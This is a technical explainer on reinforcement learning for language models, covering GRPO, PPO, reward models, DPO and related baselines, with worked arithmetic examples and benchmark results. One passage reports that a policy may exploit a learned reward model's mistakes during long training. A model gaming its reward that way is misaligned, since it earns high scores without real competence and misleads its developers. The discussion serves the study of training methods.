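# Training language models on comparisons of their own responses: GRPO and related methods that need no human-written reasoning

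## Training a model to reason without written reasoning

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains a language model on its own attempts at a question. The model writes several responses, a program or a second model scores them, and a training step makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores for what it tries. Some related methods use judgements about which of two responses is better instead of scores. None of these methods requires anyone to write out a solution.

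### Tokens, responses and rationales

Take the question "What is 17 × 24?" A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, and it writes them one at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever it has written so far, and then draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of those steps:

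$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the usual reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. The policy in this case is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses.

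Suppose the model answers "The answer is 408" in four tokens, to which it gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.4. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole response, about 0.17. For longer responses the product quickly becomes tiny (500 tokens at 0.9 each come to roughly $10^{-23}$), so in practice people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and most of the mathematics below uses this fact.

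A response is everything the model writes for the question, including the reasoning and the final answer. For example, it might be "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, and 340 + 68 is 408." The same text is a rationale, a written explanation of how to reach an answer, when it is used as a training example. A teacher or another model may have written it.

### Three training signals for one question

The most direct way to use the rationale above is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce it token by token. SFT needs a rationale for every question and pushes the model towards one way of solving it. The example splits 24 into 20 and 4, although 17 × 25 − 17 would have worked just as well.

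Alternatively, the model writes its own response and a program called a checker scores only the final answer. The checker extracts that answer, compares it with 408 and returns a reward, typically 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains how the checking works. For mathematics, the model puts its final answer in a marked box, and a simple pattern search extracts it. For programming, the checker runs the code. A function meant to return Fibonacci numbers has to give 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10, and it earns the reward if every test passes (some set-ups give partial credit). Because the checker doesn't score the reasoning, a response that reaches 408 through two errors that cancel out also receives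 a reward of 1.

Lambert was on the team that coined the term, and recalls that they first planned to call it reinforcement learning with "ground truth" rewards. They changed the name because a checker doesn't always need a single true answer to compare against; many different programs can pass the same Fibonacci tests, for example.

The remaining signal is a comparison, in which someone looks at two responses, A and B, and says that A is better. If A ends in 408 and B in 398, the comparison gives less information than the answer key, because both could be wrong. But if both end in 408 and A is easier to follow, the comparison shows a difference that the answer key can't. Many requests also have no answer key. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where a good response has to be clear, accurate and complete, and a pattern search can't check for those qualities.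 A model that scores or compares responses in place of a person is called a judge.

Training without written reasoning still requires supervision. Someone has to know that 17 × 24 is 408, write the Fibonacci tests, or read pairs of responses and choose the better one. These labels take less work to produce than rationales, sometimes much less, but they determine what the training rewards, so a wrong answer key or a careless comparison will steer the model as surely as a good one. The model has also already learned from many written explanations, because the web text in its first training stage contains plenty of worked arithmetic.

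### From a reward to an update

Training by imitation raises the probability of the text provided. When a model is trained with a reward instead, it has no text to copy, only a number given after the response is complete. The policy gradient, which takes a few lines to derive, uses that number to compute a change in the parameters.

The aim is a high expected reward, meaning the reward $R(y)$ of each possible response weighted by how likely the policy is to write it:

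$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

To improve $J$, we need its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest. The reward of a given response doesn't depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities change. The derivative of a logarithm gives the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, and substituting it yields

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

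This rewriting makes the method practical. No computer can sum over every possible response, but the right-hand side is an average over responses that the policy produces, so sampling a handful of them gives an estimate. For each sampled response, the training step moves the parameters in the direction that makes that response more likely, by an amount proportional to its reward. The calculation doesn't use a derivative of the reward, so the checker can be any program, even one that only compares two strings.

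The basic version of this method assigns credit crudely. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the method multiplies every term by the same reward. The step "17 × 20 is 340" therefore gets as much credit as a pointless remark two lines earlier.

The estimate is also noisy, because it rests on a few lucky or unlucky samples. The standard remedy is to subtract a number $b$, the baseline, from every reward. This looks like tampering with the objective, but it leaves the expected update as it was:

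$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero and the baseline term averages to zero. This holds as long as $b$ does not depend on the response whose reward it is subtracted from, though it may differ between questions.

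A toy case shows how subtracting a baseline reduces noise. Suppose the policy has a single parameter $\theta$, which sets the probability of answering 408 rather than 398 through the logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p$ for the right answer and $-p$ for the wrong one. Let $p$ be one half, and let the rewards be 11 for right and 10 for wrong. A right answer produces an update of 11 × 0.5 = +5.5, and a wrong one produces 10 × (−0.5) = −5. The average update is +0.25, which is in the correct direction, but each individual update is far from that average. With a baseline of 10.5, the average reward, subtracted from each reward, a right answer gives 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.25 and a wrong one gives (−0.5) × (−0.5) = +0.25, so the average update is unchanged but no longer varies between samples.

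Real cases are never this simple, and the proof covers only the average update, not its noise. In this toy case, with rewards of 1 and 0 and a policy that is right three times in four, subtracting the average reward doubles the standard deviation of the update. The average reward is a sensible default baseline, but not always the best one. A response's reward minus the baseline is called its advantage. The sign of the advantage determines whether the response becomes more or less likely, and its size determines by how much.

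*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which refines both the baseline and the size of the step. Instead of using a simple average as the baseline, PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the remaining reward at each point. Each token then has its own advantage, which depends on whether the outcome was better or worse than the critic predicted there. PPO also makes several updates from one batch of samples. To limit how far these move the policy, it tracks the probability ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. With the common limit of 0.2, the objective stops encouraging a token with a positive advantage once its ratio exceeds 1.2, and stops discouraging a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls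 below 0.8. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39, worse than random, without any limit. For language models, the critic is usually another network about as large as the policy, and it has to be kept in memory and trained alongside it.

### Scores from comparisons

The policy gradient needs a number for each response, and a comparison supplies only an order. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If we write each strength as $e^{r}$, where the score $r$ can be any number, this becomes

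$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The chance that A is preferred to B depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give even odds, a lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work the same way. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, so comparisons can't show how good a response is in absolute terms. This does little harm in training, because a baseline would remove the constant anyway. The formula also makes the stronger assumption that all responses can be ranked on a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Lambert describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

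A network called the reward model learns to score responses by training on pairs where the winner is known. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the winner. The loss is 0.31 when the winner scores 1 point higher than the loser and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, so training raises the scores of winners and lowers those of losers. The trained reward model can then score responses that no person has looked at.

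Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that learning from human comparisons could work on a useful scale, though with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. Contractors watched two clips of an agent, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one, call a tie or decline to compare. The reward model trained on these judgments as they came in, while the agent trained on the reward model's scores. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

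Two details of that work also matter for language models. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because, in some of their domains, people found them easier to give than absolute scores. They also adjusted the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Under the plain formula, a person almost never picks an option that scores much lower than the other, but in practice people press the wrong button at a fairly constant rate, however obvious the choice.

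### From preference learning to DeepSeek-R1

Christiano and colleagues published their paper in June 2017, and PPO followed in July. From 2019 researchers applied the two methods together to language models, first for tasks such as summarising. The recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022 became standard: SFT on example responses, then a reward model fitted to human comparisons, then reinforcement learning against that reward model. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way, and its success made the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback" familiar.

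The recipe has many parts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method introduced in May 2023, trains the policy on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. According to Lambert, DPO produced no clearly influential model for several months, until developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then made it popular for training open models.

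Researchers were also working on training with checkable answers during this period. In 2022 and 2023, methods such as STaR and TRICE had already used known correct answers to train models on reasoning they had generated themselves. In February 2024, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO, which drops PPO's critic and uses the average reward of several responses to the same question as its baseline. GRPO raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, when the model reasoned in words.

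The term RLVR dates from the Tülu 3 project in the autumn of 2024. It refers to the source of the reward, so it covers training with different algorithms, including PPO, which Tülu 3 used. Tülu 3 applied RLVR as a small final stage of training, on roughly 10,000 questions. By then, OpenAI had shown how much further such training could go with o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek did the same in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, and released the model's weights and training recipe. Reinforcement learning for R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the GPU hours used to pretrain the underlying model.

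R1 is the best-known model that learned to reason from rewards, but its training also relied heavily on written reasoning, much of it from models that had themselves been trained with rewards. According to Lambert, DeepSeek began with SFT on more than 100,000 reasoning samples, which it had drawn from an earlier model, R1-Zero, and filtered heavily. It then ran a long stage of reinforcement learning on checkable questions, followed by another round of SFT on about 800,000 examples, many of them the model's own filtered responses. The final stage was more reinforcement learning, with both checkers and reward models.

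## How GRPO turns a group of scored responses into an update

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* and used it a year later for R1's reinforcement learning. GRPO is a policy gradient method that uses the average reward of a group of responses as its baseline, instead of PPO's critic.

### One training step

A step begins with a batch of questions. The policy samples $G$ responses to each one (the examples below use anything from 4 to 64), and a checker or reward model gives response $i$ a reward $R_i$. The rewards then become advantages:

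$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{s}, \qquad m = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} (R_j - m)^2}$$

Subtracting the group mean $m$ leaves above-average responses with a positive number and the rest with a negative one. Dividing by the standard deviation $s$ puts every group on the same scale, so it makes no difference whether a correct response earns 1 or 100, as long as wrong ones earn 0. Every token of response $i$ then gets the same advantage $A_i$, and the update raises or lowers the probability of those tokens accordingly. In pseudocode:

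```
for each training step:
    old_policy = copy of policy
    draw a batch of questions
    for each question x:
        sample responses y[1..G] from old_policy
        R[i] = score(x, y[i])            for i = 1..G
        m, s = mean(R), standard_deviation(R)
        A[i] = (R[i] - m) / (s + tiny)   for i = 1..G
        give A[i] to every token of y[i]
    repeat one or more times:
        change policy to increase the objective J
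```

The tiny constant prevents a division by zero when every response in a group gets the same reward. Each reward then equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards have no effect on the update.

### Eight responses to one question

Suppose a weak policy writes these eight responses to "What is 17 × 24?", and the checker looks only for 408 at the end.

| | Response | Reward | Advantage |
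|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, the sum is 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 is 350, 17 × 4 is 58, the sum is 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, the sum is 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 58, the sum is 398 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 72, the sum is 412 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 6 | 17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 64, the sum is 404 | 0 | −0.58 |
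| 7 | 17 × 20 is 320, 17 × 4 is 68, the sum is 388 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 17 × 25 is 425, minus 7 is 418 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for each correct response and 0.0625 for each wrong one. The average over all eight responses is 0.1875, and its square root, 0.433, is the standard deviation. A correct response therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero, because the two correct responses total +3.46 and the six wrong ones total −3.46.

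When every reward is 1 or 0, the standard deviation depends only on the number of correct responses, $k$, and equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) uses this to simplify the update for a question. Each response has a gradient, the direction that would make that response more likely. The update is the standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient of the correct responses and that of the wrong ones. In the example, the update is 0.433 times that difference, before scaling by the learning rate.

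This calculation does not depend on how a response reached its answer. Response 2 gets both products wrong, but the errors happen to cancel, so every token receives the same +1.73 as in Response 1, whose reasoning is sound. That includes the tokens of "17 × 20 is 350". Response 3 multiplies correctly and makes a mistake only in the final addition, but all its tokens receive −0.58, including those in the correct steps.

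An update can make a correct step less likely and a wrong one more likely. Five of the eight responses open with the correct product, 340, but only one of the five reaches the right final answer. If the responses are equally long, the advantages for that opening sum to 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about −0.58. The false product 350 appears once, in a response with the right final answer, so its advantage is +1.73. On this group alone, the update makes the policy worse at multiplying 17 by 20.

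More samples usually correct this. A second error that exactly cancels the first is rare, so most responses that open with 350 end up wrong and get negative advantages. Over many groups, an opening tends to become more likely if responses that start with it succeed more often than the policy's responses overall. This does not guarantee that the reasoning ends up sound.

### The full objective

In the notation used so far, the objective from *DeepSeekMath* is

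$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\,(J_1+\dots+J_G)\right], \qquad J_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big[\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big]-\beta D_{i,t}\Big\}$$

where, for token $t$ of response $i$,

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}, \qquad D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}-1$$

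The expectation averages over questions and over groups sampled from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the copy of the policy made at the start of the step. The factor $1/G$ averages over the responses in a group, and $1/|y_i|$ averages over the $|y_i|$ tokens in each response. Dividing by length and by the standard deviation changes how much different responses and questions count. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a version without either division and reports that its wrong responses were much shorter.

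Training can change the probability ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, but the advantage is fixed once the responses are scored. Just after sampling, the two policies are identical, so the ratio is 1 and its gradient equals the gradient of the log-probability. The first update is therefore an ordinary policy gradient step with $A_i$ in place of the reward. The "min" and "clip" come from PPO and limit how far a batch can move the policy. They take effect only if training makes further updates from the same samples.

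$D_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets its weight. PPO for language models normally subtracts this penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps it as a separate term, so the advantages depend only on the scores.

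How much does the penalty matter next to the advantage? For the first update, the gradient of the objective multiplies each token's log-probability gradient by

$$A_i+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}-1\right)$$

DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04. If the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the second part is −0.02; if it gives half the probability, the second part is +0.04. These corrections are small compared with advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. In a unanimous group, the advantages are zero, so only the penalty contributes to the update.

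### DeepSeek's first experiments

DeepSeek first trained its model with SFT on 776,000 mathematical problems with written solutions. For reinforcement learning, it used about 144,000 of those questions, all related to MATH or to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The policy generated 64 responses of at most 1,024 tokens to each question, and DeepSeek updated it once per batch. The scores came from a reward model that DeepSeek had trained on responses labelled by whether their answers were correct. The first GRPO run therefore used an answer key only indirectly, unlike the RLVR that later made the method popular.

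Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 82.9% to 88.2%, alongside the gain of about five points on MATH. *DeepSeekMath* also reports gains on benchmarks left out of the reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese school mathematics test, and from 73.2% to 79.6% on MGSM-zh. MGSM-zh consists of GSM8K problems in Chinese, so it mostly tests transfer between languages. Reinforcement learning also raised scores on both tests when the model could write Python programs, even though the training had used only reasoning in words.

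The outcome-scored version of GRPO described above gives each response a single score. DeepSeek also tried a step-scored version, in which a reward model scores each reasoning step. This version normalises all the step scores in a group together, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one. Suppose a group has two responses, one with step scores of 1 and 1 and the other with 1 and 0. The four scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each 1 becomes +0.58 and the 0 becomes −1.73. In the first response, tokens get +1.15 in the first step and +0.58 in the second. In the second response, tokens in the first step get −1.15 even though that step scored 1, because their advantage includes the −1.73 that tokens in the second step get.

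A comparison on a 1.3-billion-parameter model tested four methods on two benchmarks:

- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, on correct responses from the starting model, did worst.
- An online version, which took fresh responses from the current policy, was about level with it early on and pulled clearly ahead later.
- Outcome-scored GRPO did better again. Unlike both fine-tuning methods, it pushes down wrong responses and adjusts the strength of each push to the score.
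- Step-scored GRPO did best.

This is evidence from one small model, and step scores are harder to obtain than answers. *DeepSeekMath* notes that about 20% of the labels were wrong in PRM800K, a dataset of step ratings by trained annotators. DeepSeek later avoided both kinds of learned reward model for R1-Zero because it found that a policy may exploit their mistakes during a long training run.

Reward models also go out of date as the policy changes. DeepSeek therefore tried retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses, mixed with 10% of the old data, and resetting the reference model to the current policy before continuing. Two rounds improved results, with most of the gain coming from the first.

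In another test, DeepSeek sampled several responses per question and compared majority voting with pass@k, the chance that at least one response is correct. Reinforcement learning improved the majority vote but not pass@k. DeepSeek concluded that training had made correct responses more frequent without adding to the model's fundamental abilities.

### How widely GRPO is used

Cameron R. Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* calls GRPO the most common reinforcement learning algorithm for training open reasoning models, while PPO remains the usual choice for learning from human preferences. DeepSeek-R1 did most to popularise GRPO, according to *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Open models such as Qwen2.5 then also adopted it, and developers have since applied it to agents that use external tools. It is still a common starting point.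 *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, advises starting with plain GRPO and adding a modification only when a run shows the fault that the modification fixes.

### Relatives with other baselines

Several other methods also work without a critic but calculate the advantage differently. The table applies them to the eight responses above, without any KL penalty. The REINFORCE++ rows assume that half the responses in the whole batch are correct and that the batch's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4 after each group's mean is subtracted.

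| Method | Subtract | Divide by | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Mean of the group | Group standard deviation | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| RLOO | Mean of the other seven responses | – | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| ReMax | Reward of the greedy response (here wrong) | – | +1 | 0 |
| REINFORCE++ | Mean of the batch | Batch standard deviation | +1 | −1 |
| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | Mean of the group | Batch standard deviation | +1.88 | −0.63 |

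RLOO stands for "REINFORCE leave-one-out", and REINFORCE is the name of the basic policy gradient algorithm, from 1992. RLOO addresses a flaw in GRPO's baseline. A baseline should not depend on the response it is subtracted from, and a group mean includes that response's own reward. RLOO leaves it out. The result differs from GRPO's centred reward by a constant factor, as a few lines of algebra in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) show:

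$$R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j \;=\; R_i-\frac{Gm-R_i}{G-1} \;=\; \frac{G}{G-1}\,(R_i-m)$$

Including a response's own reward in the group mean therefore only makes the centred reward slightly too small. The correction factor is 8/7 for eight responses and 64/63 for 64, and a small increase in the learning rate makes up for it. According to Lambert, GRPO and RLOO also differ in practice in whether the KL penalty is part of the reward or a separate term, and in whether training uses PPO's clipping. *What Broke & Why* describes the effect of switching from GRPO to RLOO as modest at reasonable group sizes.

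The leave-one-out estimator (RLOO) dates from 2019. In *Back to Basics* (2024), Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues applied it to language models in the same month that DeepSeek introduced GRPO. They trained Llama and Pythia models on summarisation and dialogue, using reward models fitted to human preferences. RLOO outperformed PPO, DPO and a method that fine-tunes on only the best of several sampled responses. Even a simpler policy gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. They argue that PPO's noise-reduction methods suit policies that start out random, whereas a pretrained language model already puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens, so its updates are less noisy. They did not test this on long mathematical reasoning.

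*ReMax* (Li, Xu and colleagues, October 2023) appeared four months before DeepSeek introduced GRPO. It samples one response to a question and generates a second by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. The reward of the greedy response is the baseline. This baseline doesn't depend on the sampled response, so it leaves the expected update unchanged, and it requires only one extra response. With rewards of 1 and 0, however, a sample changes the policy only when exactly one of the two responses is correct. Li and colleagues worked with reward models, whose finer-grained scores make ties less likely. In training a 7-billion-parameter model, ReMax used about 46% less GPU memory than PPO and ran about 1.6 times as fast.

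*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces GRPO's group standard deviation with statistics from the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. The researchers argue that a standard deviation from four or eight responses is unreliable. They also argue that it depends on the reward it rescales, which biases the result in a way that no constant factor can correct. The basic version needs only one response per question, so a batch can cover many more questions. A second version, intended for harder reasoning tasks, samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's mean as GRPO does, and then divides by the standard deviation of the batch.

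In a test on general chat requests, the one-response version of REINFORCE++ scored 46.7, against 46.8 for GRPO with four responses, 45.1 for ReMax and 44.6 for RLOO. Sampling a group therefore brought almost no benefit over REINFORCE++ on that kind of task. Hu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve competition problems with Python. Across five sets of problems, the version with a group baseline averaged 24.1%, GRPO 22.6% and PPO 21.9%. About 70% of the lead over GRPO came from AIME 2025, a contest with only 30 problems, and GRPO was slightly ahead on AIME 2024. The group-baseline version also calculated the KL penalty differently, so the result does not isolate the effect of normalising over the batch.

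Hu and colleagues' most dramatic result comes from training on 30 questions. GRPO reached 95% on those questions and 0% on the following year's contest, while REINFORCE++ reached 71% and 2.5%. The GRPO model memorised more, but neither model learned much that carried over to the new contest. ScaleRL, a set of experiments by another team that used 16,000 GPU hours, is a better guide to the size of the difference. Hu and colleagues report that in those experiments, normalising over the batch was only slightly better than normalising within each group, both in final performance and in use of compute.

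## Group scores as pairwise comparisons

GRPO scores each response relative to the average of its group. This is algebraically equivalent to a set of comparisons between individual responses, which makes GRPO similar to DPO.

### From a group average to pairs

The group mean $m$ is the sum of the rewards divided by $G$, so

$$R_i - m = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_i - R_j)$$

A centred reward is the average difference between a response's reward and every reward in the group, including its own, which adds zero. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, write the standard deviation in terms of differences too:

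$$s^2 = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i<j}(R_i - R_j)^2$$

This sum counts each pair of responses once. The whole advantage therefore depends only on differences between rewards.

The same substitution works for the update. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of response $i$'s log-probability, divided by the response's length. Without the KL penalty, the first update after sampling is the average of $A_i g_i$ over the group. Each pair of responses contributes two terms to it, $(R_i - R_j)g_i$ and $(R_j - R_i)g_j$, and these combine into one:

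$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, g_i = \frac{1}{G^2 s}\sum_{i<j}(R_i - R_j)(g_i - g_j)$$

Each pair pushes the probability of the higher-reward response up and that of the other down, in proportion to the difference between their rewards. A pair with equal rewards has no effect.

The eight responses to "What is 17 × 24?" form 28 pairs. One pair has two correct responses, 15 have two wrong ones, and the remaining 2 × 6 = 12 have one of each. Only those 12 count, each with a weight of 1 / (64 × 0.433) = 0.036. Each correct response is in six of them and each wrong one is in two, for total weights of 0.217 and 0.072. These equal the sizes of the earlier advantages, 1.73 and 0.58, divided by the group size.

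The pairs also show, more clearly than a column of advantages, that GRPO assigns some credit within a response wherever a right and a wrong response share an opening. Responses 1 and 3 are identical up to the last number, which is 408 in one and 398 in the other. If they are equally long, their gradients cancel over the shared text, so this pair affects only the final addition.

But a pair improves the model only if its verdict is sound. Response 2 beats Response 3 even though Response 2 makes two errors that cancel out and Response 3 multiplies correctly. Training on this pair therefore makes the incorrect product, 350, more likely and the correct one, 340, less likely.

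### The DPO loss

DPO has pairs from the start. Its derivation begins with the usual goal of learning from human preferences: a high expected reward, minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference model. If training could set the probability of every response freely, the best policy would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

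where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$R(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over all possible responses. But it is the same for any two responses to one question, so it drops out of the difference between their rewards, and the Bradley–Terry formula needs only that difference. DPO puts the policy in training in the place of $\pi^*$ and minimises

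$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

Here $y^+$ is the better response, $y^-$ is the worse one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the loss for training a reward model, except that a response's score is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu et al., 2025) sorts training methods by whether they require the exact value of the reward, the difference between two rewards, or only which response is better. DPO is in the last group, which requires the least information.

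The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

Here $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities, this time not divided by length. As before, the difference between them pushes the better response up and the worse one down. The factor $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is 0.5 at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model agree. It falls to 0.12 when $\Delta$ reaches 2 and rises to 0.88 when $\Delta$ is −2, so the push is strongest for pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order.

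### Same pairs, different weights

*Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradients of GRPO and DPO. Both use the gradient of a right response's log-probability minus that of a wrong one. GRPO averages this difference over all right–wrong pairs for a question and multiplies the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. DPO multiplies each pair's difference by $\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$. Both factors are positive, so each pair moves the model in the same direction under both methods. The proof assumes rewards of 1 or 0, no clipping, and gradients of whole responses, without division by length.

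| | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Fresh, from the current policy | Usually a stored dataset |
| Weight of a right–wrong pair | Equal for all pairs in the group | Shrinks as the policy separates the pair |
| Reference model | In a separate KL penalty | In the weight of each pair |
| Size of the reward gap | Counts, in groups larger than two | Ignored |

Truong and colleagues conclude that DPO keeps GRPO's direction of optimisation, which is more than the theorem supports. Suppose one pair pushes a parameter up by 1 and another pushes it down by 0.5. With equal weights, the parameter goes up. But if the policy has already separated the responses in the first pair, DPO might weight the pairs at 0.12 and 0.5, which moves the parameter down.

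Truong and colleagues' own experiments also support this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to plan the steps of an agent that can search the web and run Python. Plain DPO, trained on the best and worst of four fresh attempts, scored 61.6% on Bamboogle, a set of search questions, and 30% on the AIME 2024 contest. A version of GRPO for agents scored 69.6% and 40%. Adding comparisons between matching steps of the two attempts raised DPO's scores to 76% and 43.3%, above those of the GRPO version. Giving hard pairs extra weight raised them further, to 81.6% and 50%.

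When training makes several updates from the same samples, GRPO's objective is still the difference between the scores of correct and wrong responses, but each score is an average of clipped probability ratios. The correct and wrong responses in a pair reach their clipping limits separately, so training on the pair can keep lowering the probability of the wrong response after it has stopped raising that of the correct one.

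### Groups of two

If GRPO learns from pairwise comparisons, two responses per question should be enough, even though two samples give a very poor estimate of the average reward. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *It Takes Two* by training with groups of two and groups of sixteen.

In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 if exactly one response is correct, and zero otherwise. Let $p$ be the chance that the policy answers correctly. A correct response gets +1 only when its partner is wrong, so its advantage averages $1-p$. Similarly, a wrong response's advantage averages $-p$. Averaged over many pairs, these are the advantages we would get by subtracting the true success rate from each reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, even though a single pair is not enough to determine that rate.

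Wu and colleagues also argue that pairing reduces noise. The same model writes both responses to the same question, so their gradients should be correlated, and subtracting one from the other removes some of the noise they share. However, if the two gradients have equal variance, plain subtraction lowers the variance only when their correlation is above one half.

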